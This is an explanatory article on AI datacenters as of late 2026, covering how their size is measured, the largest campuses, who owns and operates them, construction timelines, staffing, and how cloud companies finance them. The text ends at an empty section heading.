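# AI datacenters and the cloud companies that build and run them

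## What an AI datacenter is and how its size is measured

An AI datacenter is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, filled mostly with chips made for training and running artificial-intelligence models. Companies have run datacenters for decades to hold websites, email and business records, but AI datacenters are newer and far larger. In early December 2026 the biggest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computers can draw about 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

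Most public figures on the size of AI datacenters come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements. The 99 sites on its list have a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of power capacity for computing hardware, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 GW. Epoch estimates that the list covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

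### Training and inference

Today's AI models are very long lists of numbers called model weights. Training sets those numbers, and inference means using the finished model to answer requests. The weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, so anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

Training takes more arithmetic than any single chip could get through. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from late 2025, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations. One H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, would need about 8,000 years to do that at its theoretical top speed. The 100,000 or so that xAI used could do it in a month at that speed, but in practice it takes longer because chips never run at their peak the whole time.

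Those 100,000 chips have to work together throughout training, which proceeds in many thousands of steps. At each step, groups of chips run different batches of training data through the current weights and calculate how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups then pool their results and apply the same change everywhere, so they all begin the next step with identical weights. A slow chip or a bad cable can delay all the other chips, so builders want training chips close together on one very fast network.

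Inference is easier to spread across sites than training. A large model may need several chips, or a whole cabinet of them, to hold one copy of its weights, and those chips have to work closely together. But a copy serving a user in Ohio doesn't need to exchange data with one serving a user in Japan, so an operator can put copies wherever it has spare machines. Distance from the user usually matters little too. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model writing 100 words a second needs ten seconds for a thousand-word answer. A few uses, such as self-driving cars, need faster replies.

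The same chips can do both training and inference. Project Rainier is a group of Amazon sites that serves the AI company Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most of its chips, spread across three US states, were doing inference. Anthropic used some of the chips for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using its models. So "a training site" usually describes how a company is using a building at a given time, which an outsider can't determine by looking at the building from above.

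### How an AI campus differs from an ordinary cloud datacenter

A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services rents computing to a huge number of customers, most of whom want a small slice of a machine. It groups its datacenters into regions, each a geographic area, and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more datacenters with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are far enough apart that one fire or power cut should not shut down two of them, but close enough that a customer such as a bank can keep a live copy of its database in each and switch to another zone if one fails.

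An AI campus is one site with one or more buildings filled mostly with AI chips, often all used by a single AI lab. It is designed to hold as many chips as possible in one place. A company that has invested $30 billion or more in one campus does not normally keep a second one idle as a spare. Inference can move to other sites that have room, but a training run that fills the campus has no obvious alternative site.

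Computers in a datacenter sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. An ordinary rack commonly uses about 10 kilowatts (kW). Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 AI chips, takes up half a square metre of floor and uses more than 100 kW, about as much as a hundred American homes.

The boundary between campuses is partly a matter of convention. Epoch counts nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) as one datacenter if they share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they do not share a network. A single entry in its rankings may therefore include several separate clusters of machines, and the largest training run does not necessarily take place at the largest site.

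### Measuring a site by its electricity

People in the industry usually give the size of a site in megawatts, which causes confusion because the figure depends on which equipment is counted. The smallest figure covers only the AI chips. A larger one adds the processors, memory and networking in the same servers. IT power is the electrical capacity for all the computing hardware, including the switches between servers and the machines that manage them. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and power supplies.

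The gaps between these figures are large. For the GB200 NVL72, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to estimate IT power. Companies also choose which figure to report. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, described the first cluster at Colossus 2 in a stock-market filing as about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the same cluster at 239 MW, because Epoch took the company to mean server power and added 14% for the remaining IT equipment.

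All of these are capacities, meaning the most power the equipment can draw. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because machines are sometimes idle or down for maintenance.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the power entering the site reached the computers. Operators generally publish an annual average, calculated by dividing total energy use by IT energy use over the year. Google's average across its datacenters was 1.09 in 2025. Sizing a power line requires the peak PUE, which is the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Where Epoch lacks better evidence about a site, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon)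 and 1.4 for other operators.

That assumption can change which site looks bigger. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, in first place by IT power, ahead of Colossus 2. With the default ratios:

- New Carlisle: 1,037 MW × 1.2 ≈ 1,244 MW of total facility power
- Colossus 2: 946 MW × 1.4 ≈ 1,324 MW of total facility power

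So the site with less IT power may have needed more electricity, but the peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4 are defaults based on the type of company, not measurements from these two sites. If New Carlisle's true peak PUE were 1.28 or more, it would have needed more electricity than Colossus 2. The IT figures are also estimates, and Epoch reckons that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, which is much wider than the gap between the two sites. Epoch has since raised its estimate of Colossus 2's IT power to 1,246 MW, which puts it ahead in both IT power and electricity needed.

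### Measuring a site by its computing capacity

Epoch uses the H100-equivalent to measure how much computing a site can do, rather than how much electricity it takes in. It adds up the theoretical top speed of all the site's AI chips in 8-bit arithmetic and divides by the speed of one H100, about 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch believes most frontier training runs use this low-precision arithmetic.

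A chip count alone would be misleading because chips differ in speed. In October 2025 the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 of the company's own Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* converts to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had only about 110,000 Nvidia chips, but they were of a newer and much faster type, equal to 278,000 H100s.

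Megawatts are misleading in the same way, because sites get different amounts of computing capacity from each one. New Carlisle gets about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has recent Nvidia chips, gets about 1,240, so it has more computing capacity than New Carlisle while using a fifth less power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the 170 MW at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, supports 81,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer than 480 per megawatt.

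The unit measures the chips' maximum arithmetic speed. It doesn't account for how much memory the chips have, how fast the network between them is, or how well the software keeps them busy, so two sites with the same score could take quite different times to train the same model. For most sites, Epoch also has to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, and any error in the power estimate carries over to the computing estimate.

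### The largest sites

The table gives Epoch's estimates for the five largest operating sites and the five largest planned ones. Two sites are on both lists, so the table has eight. Current figures are the latest for each site, and planned figures are mostly those of 6 November 2026. A dash marks a site that is not among the five largest planned.

| Site | Current IT power (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion | Current H100-equivalents |
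|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,531 | 2027 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 | At full size | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | – | – | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | – | – | 769,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | 2028 | 446,000 |
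| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | 2028 | 0 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 1,632 | 2028 | 0 |

Some of the "current" capacity in the table is estimated. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. The other 206 MW is a guess from the pace of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts the last two buildings as running from 1 November because earlier buildings took about seven months to get from a similar state to operation. The latest 127 MW at New Carlisle is estimated using a similar rule of thumb about how long a building takes to start up after its roof is on.

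Planned figures change much more. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for the Wisconsin site by late 2027. Microsoft has since changed the layout, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 2.7 GW in total at the default PUE, down from 3.3 GW.

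Company announcements can give even larger figures. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives 5 GW of IT capacity for the campus that houses Hyperion, three times what Epoch projects for 2028. Both numbers could be right, since Epoch looks only two or three years ahead and Meta may build for longer. But comparing one company's announcement with another site's operating capacity will give a very wrong idea of who is ahead.

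### How fast the record grows

In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. It calculated this by fitting a line to the logarithm of the largest site's capacity at each date.

Two observed points give a rough check. On 2 September 2024 the record-holder was Colossus 1, also in Memphis, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. On 28 May 2026 it was Meta Prometheus, with about 760,000. The record grew 7.6 times, or 2.9 doublings, in just under 21 months, which is one doubling every 7.1 months. Starting three weeks earlier, from a Google site in Nebraska with about 80,000, gives 6.6 months. The result therefore depends on the starting point. Epoch's estimates also varied when it changed the data at random within plausible errors, with most fits falling between 2.3 and 5.1 times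 a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

Epoch's dataset also contains projections for dates that were still in the future in June, which do not belong in the check. Some have held up and others have not. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to take the record in July with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and later evidence suggests that it did so in mid-June. Epoch also expected Meta Prometheus to reach a million by October, but the latest estimate is still 770,000. The newest figure for Colossus 2, 1,475,000, would put the doubling time since September 2024 at almost exactly seven months.

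Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a September 2026 finding that the record for IT power at a single site doubles every ten months, which is growth of about 2.3x a year. The difference between the two rates suggests that record sites get around 40% more computing out of each megawatt every year, as newer chips replace older ones.

Epoch projected in June that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the size of the largest site to jump back to the trend around the start of 2028, when a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion should each reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more.

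## Who owns, builds, runs and rents an AI campus

At the campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns only the chips. Lancium owns the land, and a joint venture of three other firms owns the buildings. OpenAI, whose models run on the chips, owns none of these. Crusoe, a member of the joint venture, built the site and runs its power and cooling. Epoch's rankings list one owner for each site, and for Abilene they list Oracle.

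"The datacenter's owner" could mean the landowner, the developer, the owner of the buildings or the owner of the chips. Another company may run the site, and the AI lab that uses it may be separate too. Some companies take on most of these roles, but at Abilene almost every role belongs to someone different.

### Abilene, from the land up

Lancium arrived in Abilene in 2021. By March 2025, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), it had built a 200 MW substation to connect the campus to the high-voltage grid and was working on a second, 1 GW substation. Crusoe has a ground lease on part of Lancium's land, so the buildings there can belong to someone else. Once those buildings are running, Lancium makes fairly few day-to-day decisions. It looks after the electrical connection and chooses who else may build on the campus.

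Crusoe, the developer, designs the buildings, hires contractors, orders equipment and decides what to build first. It started in 2018 as a cryptocurrency miner and had never built anything close to this size, which made the project hard to finance. Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing* credits Primary Digital Infrastructure, a new firm founded by datacenter veterans, with bringing the parties together, though that account comes largely from Primary's managing director. Primary put in comparatively little money. The third partner, the investment firm Blue Owl, provided capital.

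The three own the buildings together and borrowed from lenders led by J.P. Morgan to pay for construction. A building's owner decides who gets the lease, on what terms, and whether to sell, but makes these big decisions rarely.

Oracle is their tenant. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Oracle had taken a 15-year lease on the site and planned to install about 400,000 Nvidia chips. Oracle chooses the hardware, decides when to repair or replace it, and rents it to OpenAI.

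The "operator" of a site like this can be the company that runs the building, including its power, cooling and doors, or the company that runs the servers. Oracle runs the servers as part of its cloud. According to CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development*, Crusoe's role in the first two buildings includes operating them. Saxena (2026) reported in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that Crusoe mixes grid power with power from its own gas plant, depending on what is available.

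Even working servers have to stop if the building's power or cooling fails. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, citing the news site The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

OpenAI decides which model to train on the chips, when to start or stop a run, how much capacity to keep for answering users, and whether to rent more. It trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. OpenAI had planned to expand there to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in March 2026, and Microsoft took the adjoining site instead. Crusoe is constructing two buildings for Microsoft, each with 336 MW of IT power, and expects the first to have electricity in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft will then have the same landowner and developer.

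### Other ways to divide the roles

The table compares five common arrangements. Its information on chip owners and users comes mostly from Epoch AI, which marks some users as likely rather than confirmed.

| Arrangement | Example | Chip owner | User | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company builds for one lab | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon also designs the chips |
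| A cloud company serves a lab and itself | Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft is a tenant at Atlanta |
| A company builds for itself | Google's own campuses | Google | Google and its cloud customers | Google designs most of its chips |
| A company builds for itself | Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | Outside investors will own part of the site |
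| A neocloud rents out chips | Helios, Texas | CoreWeave | Microsoft | Microsoft is itself a cloud company |
| A neocloud rents out chips | Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Anthropic and G42 | G42 is an Emirati AI company |
| A developer rents out buildings | Project Clay, Texas | Not public | An unnamed AI cloud company | Giga Energy owns and runs the buildings |

At New Carlisle, Anthropic depends on one company for everything from the building to the chip design. OpenAI depends on more companies at Abilene, because its supplier, Oracle, relies on a landlord and on Crusoe. This arrangement let Oracle get a very large site without building it, but OpenAI gets no computing until all of them have done their part.

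Hyperscalers sometimes rent datacenters that they could have built themselves. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* notes that QTS, a datacenter developer, built the Atlanta site with Microsoft as its tenant. Knowing who owns the buildings would therefore not reveal Microsoft's involvement.

Saying that a company builds "for itself" is also imprecise, especially for Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google divides its chips among its AI lab (Google DeepMind), its other products and outside cloud customers. Those customers include Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind. Meta has rented computing from both Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so a lab's model may be running on chips owned by a company with which the lab has no contract.

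OpenAI has also signed a 20-year lease directly with a campus's owner, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The campus is in Ohio, on the site of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will own and operate it, and OpenAI will rent the buildings, as Oracle does at Abilene. The first 800 MW should come online in 2028, and construction should continue until 2032.

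### How a campus gets built

A developer first needs land, preferably a large plot near high-voltage transmission lines. Amazon chose New Carlisle for its access to such lines and its supportive local government, according to DataCenterNews.

The developer next needs an agreement with the local utility to supply power. Waiting for a connection can take longer than construction. In Northern Virginia, which has a very large number of datacenters, the wait grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024. Some developers now put power plants on their sites to avoid the wait.

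Power plants and buildings both need permits, and the time these take varies widely. Texas approved Crusoe's application for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene in six days. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate site in March 2026. Cleanview estimates that environmental groups' objections could delay that project by years if they succeed.

Contractors then put up the shell (foundations, frame, walls and roof). Next, during fit-out, they install the electrical equipment, generators, cooling and cables. Finally, the owner of the chips brings in the racks, connects them to the network and tests them. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. It assumes a longer gap if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing.

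At Abilene, Crusoe turns finished buildings over to Oracle, and Oracle later turns working computers over to OpenAI. Oracle started delivering racks to the first building in June 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all of the building's roughly 50,000 chips were running by late September. When the first building came into use, the rest of the campus was still under construction, with the third building's chillers only partly installed and the larger substation unfinished.

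Abilene's first building, with 103 MW of IT power, took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Six buildings with 618 MW took 27 months. New Carlisle went faster, taking about 16 months for its first seven buildings (398 MW) and 25 months for its first sixteen (910 MW).

The New Carlisle dates are less certain because Epoch AI inferred them mainly from the state of the roofs and generators in satellite images. But the number of chips that Amazon said were running there in October 2025 is consistent with seven buildings, so the first stage took at most 20 months.

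Companies can make a project sound quicker by choosing when to start and stop counting. Crusoe says it built and energised Abilene's first two buildings in under a year. A building is energised when it has electricity, which can be months before its computers are working. Epoch estimates that the second building was not fully running until December 2025, almost 19 months after workers started clearing the land.

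The later buildings at Abilene have also been delayed. Crusoe's permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings. Epoch estimates that they were running by late May, but Cleanview, relying on a Crusoe press release, wrote that they were still not online in June. Epoch's estimate of 1 November for the last two buildings may also be a little early, because CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November.

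Smaller sites may be faster to build. In July 2026, Giga Energy broke ground on Project Clay, a 60 MW campus northeast of Dallas with about 7% of Abilene's capacity. The company plans to open it in spring 2027, making much of the datacenter in a factory and assembling the parts on site.

### Who works there afterwards

Building a campus takes thousands of people and running it takes far fewer. These are the figures that companies have given for five projects:

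| Project | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Project Clay, Texas | 300 | 24 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 10,000 | 550 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | 35,000 | 2,500 |
| Anthropic's $50 billion building plan | 2,400 | 800 |

The Wisconsin number is the most solid because it counts full-time workers already there in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The other permanent job numbers are forecasts. Oracle's forecast for Abilene appears in Off the Kuff's *Data centers and the local housing market*, which quotes a report by the Texas radio station KUT. O'Brien's *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800* (2025) reported the figures for Anthropic. Construction figures are especially hard to compare because a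 company can count everyone who ever worked on a project or only those there at its busiest.

BIC Magazine gives expected salaries of $116,000 to $180,000 for Project Clay. Twenty-four people is a very small staff for a building that runs around the clock. Covering one position continuously takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If all 24 worked shifts, five or six would be on site at a time, and fewer after allowing for holidays and illness.

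The sites with more staff are also much bigger. Based on Epoch's power estimates, Fairwater Wisconsin has about 1.5 permanent workers per megawatt of IT power. The expected figures are about 1.2 for Abilene and 0.4 for Project Clay. Part of the gap could come from what each company counts, because a developer's figure may not include the tenant's technicians or outside security guards.

Amazon expects an investment in Indiana to create more than 1,100 skilled jobs, including positions for data center engineers, network specialists, operations managers and security specialists. People have to be on site for the physical work. Technicians swap failed servers, replace cables and bad network connectors, and unpack and install new racks. Others test the generators, service the pumps and chillers, and deal with leaks. Guards control the doors and escort visiting repair crews.

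Almost all other work can be done remotely. Each server normally has a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets an engineer in another city check the server's temperature, restart it or turn it off, even when its main software has crashed. Engineers can also update software, change network settings and move work off a faulty machine. The researchers who train a model don't need to go near the building, and most people at the site have no reason to know which model is running.

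### Who owns the chips

Although many developers and landlords are involved, a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google has around 25% of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, more than any other company, and that about three quarters of Google's share is on chips it designed. An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for the others: just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. If their total of about 9.2 million is the 46% that remains after subtracting Google's 25% from the five companies' combined 71%, the world total was about 20 million and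 Google had about 5 million.

These are estimates based on chip sales, company statements and analysts' reports. Epoch counts chips when the manufacturer records the sale, which may be months before they start running in a datacenter. It doesn't count smuggled chips, and it sometimes attributes hardware entirely to one company when outside investors own part of it.

The 71% also measures ownership rather than use. When Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave, Epoch counts them as CoreWeave's, so the five companies can use some capacity beyond their own share. They also rent out much of their own capacity to AI labs.

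OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. xAI was the only large independent lab that owned most of its computing capacity. It is now part of SpaceX, which has leased xAI's Colossus 1 site to Anthropic. Epoch's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, so they don't include the large number of Google chips that Anthropic planned to buy in 2026.

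## How the campuses are paid for

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (capex) in 2026. Capex is spending on things that last for years, and at these companies most of it goes on datacenters and the equipment inside them. The figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' forecasts every quarter. In January, the total for 2026 was about $640 billion.

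Cash from the cloud companies' existing businesses no longer covers the full cost of the campuses. The companies also sell bonds and new shares, sign long leases on other firms' buildings, and use special-purpose vehicles, which are companies created to own one project and borrow against it. If a campus earns less than planned, the form of financing determines who takes the loss and who ends up with the building.

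### Cash from the existing business

Operating cash flow is the money a company's ordinary business brings in after running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex, and it was negative at three of the four companies between July and September 2026.

| Company | Capex planned for 2026 | Capex, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | Negative |
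| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Most of these figures come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's quarterly capital spending is from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026), and Meta's free cash flow is from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

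In the twelve months to the end of the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, and it spent about $210.7 billion on property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). The difference is an outflow of $42.4 billion. CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives this figure when describing a massive cash burn in the third quarter, but it is the total for all twelve months. CNA's figure for the previous quarter, an outflow of $7.6 billion, appears to be a twelve-month total too. If so, Amazon's free cash flow in the third quarter was about $35 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025.

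Alphabet had its first quarter of negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company this spring, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter, its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, $9.1 billion less than its capex. A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine widened the gap, but free cash flow would have been negative without it. Alphabet still had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. About $75 billion of that was SpaceX stock that it can't yet sell freely, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*.

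Microsoft looks healthier partly because it uses finance leases more, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. The company gets the equipment or building now and pays over several years, so it spends less cash at the start. Microsoft and Meta include finance leases in their capex forecasts, but Amazon's $220 billion covers only cash spending, so the $720–740 billion total mixes slightly different measures. Microsoft cut its own forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering datacenter capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

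### Bonds and new shares

FactSet (2026), a financial data company, reported in July 2026 that these four companies and Oracle had taken on new debt equal to 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their total debt had reached about $700 billion. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that by June the five had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares that year, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

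According to its quarterly filing (2026), Alphabet sold $51.8 billion of bonds in six currencies in the first half of 2026, and its long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion. On average, the dollar bonds pay 4.8% a year and last 15 years. Some of the sterling bonds don't fall due until 2126.

These bonds are unsecured, so buyers are lending to Alphabet as a whole and have no special claim on any of its datacenters. If a campus stood half empty, Alphabet would keep the site and still owe the same interest, and its shareholders would bear the loss. That makes the bonds fairly safe for now, since four of the five companies have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, though the fifth, Oracle, has far more.

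A company that sells new shares never has to repay the money, but its existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the business. In June 2026 Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion share sale, the largest ever by a listed company. According to FactSet, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as capital spending on AI. The other $40 billion was mainly for taxes on employees' share awards, which Alphabet would otherwise have paid from its cash. Alphabet has also stopped buying back its own shares, according to Mint's *Alphabet swaps buybacks for data centers. Wall Street is getting nervous* (2026). Finanzen.at's *Should Investors Buy the Meta Platforms Dip?* (2026) reports that Meta plans to sell a new class of non-voting shares to help pay for its growth.

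Alphabet raised far more in the third quarter than it needed to cover its shortfall. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that it raised $41.1 billion, with $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, against a shortfall of $9.1 billion. FactSet thinks the cloud companies raised money early partly to reach investors before OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both expected to sell shares to the public.

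### Leases that have not started yet

A cloud company can also agree to rent a building that someone else will pay to construct. It needs little money upfront, but it may owe rent for 15 years or more. Under accounting rules, the company adds the lease to its balance sheet only once it can use the building. Until then, it reports the commitment in the notes to its accounts, where investors can easily miss it.

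FactSet estimates that the five companies had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments off their balance sheets in July 2026, more than their total debt. Alphabet's June accounts, for example, show about $24 billion in future payments on leases that had already begun and $85.2 billion on leases that had not. The amount owed on leases that had not begun rose to $130.5 billion by the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Those leases start between 2026 and 2031 and last between one and 26 years.

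Rijo also reports $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, mostly long-term orders for chips and other equipment. Much of this will become capex when the equipment arrives, so adding it to the capex forecasts for the next few years would count the same money twice.

### Oracle's campus in Michigan

A special-purpose vehicle gets some of its money from its owners, which is called equity, and borrows the rest. It uses the money to construct a building, then pays the lenders from the tenant's rent. The lenders usually can't demand repayment from the owners' other businesses, so they care a great deal about whether the tenant will pay. At a 2025 industry panel, a partner at the investment firm Ares said lenders would finance a single building for a tenant with a weak credit rating, but only at the highest cost (Capacity, *Datacloud USA keynote*).

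The developer Related Digital is building a campus of more than 1 GW in Saline Township, Michigan, which Oracle will use to serve OpenAI. Related Digital arranged $16 billion of funding in April 2026. CNA, citing Bloomberg, reported that Bank of America sold $14 billion of bonds and that funds linked to the investment firm Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity. The bond manager PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the bonds. Related Digital also put in some equity, but CNA didn't report how much.

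Borrowed money pays for roughly seven-eighths of the project. The owners lose their money before the bondholders lose anything, but their $2 billion can absorb only a fairly small loss. If the owners had to sell the site for $12 billion with all the bonds still outstanding, they would get nothing and the bondholders would recover about 86 cents on the dollar, before legal costs and unpaid interest.

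OpenAI could leave without causing any of this. Oracle is the tenant, so it would normally still owe rent and would have to find another user for the computers. Oracle would keep control of the campus, and it would bear the loss unless OpenAI's contract made OpenAI pay.

The bondholders could lose money if Oracle itself stops paying rent. CNA does not give the terms of the lease or the bonds, but lenders in deals like this normally have a mortgage on the property and a claim on the rent. The owners would first try to find a new tenant. If they missed payments on the bonds, a trustee acting for the bondholders could take over the project company or sell the site. Bankruptcy would slow this down. US law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease and limits how much of the future rent the landlord can claim.

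Even then, the bondholders might not get a working AI datacenter. If ownership is divided as it is at Abilene, the lenders would have a claim on the buildings, the cooling and the power connection, while the chips would belong to Oracle or to whoever lent Oracle the money for them. PIMCO does not run servers, so the lenders would probably hand the site to another cloud company as quickly as they could, and that company would decide which models ran there.

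### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta sold most of its interest in Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, to outside investors but will rent the campus. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of this project and of a similar one in Texas. The two should cost $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to pay 20%, about $8.2 billion. It will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

In October 2025, Meta announced a deal to finance Hyperion, its campus in rural Louisiana. Meta kept 20% of the venture that owns the campus, and funds run by Blue Owl, which also owns part of the buildings at Abilene, took 80%. The first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can renew or leave. Because its departure could leave lenders with losses, Meta also gave a guarantee. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus has lost too much of its value, Meta will compensate the venture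 up to a fixed limit.

If Meta left, it would therefore bear much of the loss through the guarantee and its 20% share of the venture. Blue Owl's funds and the lenders would bear the rest of any loss above the guarantee's limit. The venture, still mostly owned by Blue Owl's funds, would keep the campus and could look for a new tenant. Meta owns the chips, so it could take them away.

The short lease gives Meta flexibility and keeps most of the cost out of its capex figures. Meta's $135–145 billion capex forecast therefore excludes most of the money going into two of its largest projects.

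### When Google guarantees the rent

Many AI companies are too new or unprofitable for lenders to trust them to pay 15 years of rent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has started to guarantee the rent for some of them. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a way for Google to sell its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). A developer can borrow more cheaply when Alphabet guarantees the lease, and the new datacenter gives Google somewhere to put more TPUs.

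*Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet had signed $16.9 billion of these guarantees by the end of 2025 and $48.0 billion by the end of September 2026. Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion. It doesn't name the tenants.

If one of these tenants stops paying, Alphabet pays the rent, and in some deals the electricity bill, so the developer and its lenders still get their money. Alphabet can then use the datacenter itself or rent it to someone else. An AI lab's failure could therefore leave Google with more computing capacity, although it would be paying for that capacity and might not need it. Under some conditions, Alphabet can also pay a fee to end the guarantee.

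Sean also counts $22.8 billion of other guarantees, mainly for power equipment, which brings Alphabet's total to $98.5 billion. Based on El Espectador's figures, these other guarantees seem to consist of $16.2 billion for energy equipment and $6.6 billion for TPU systems that Alphabet might have to buy back from customers. Alphabet has not spent any of the $98.5 billion, and would have to pay the full amount only if all of these arrangements went wrong.

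### How long the chips last

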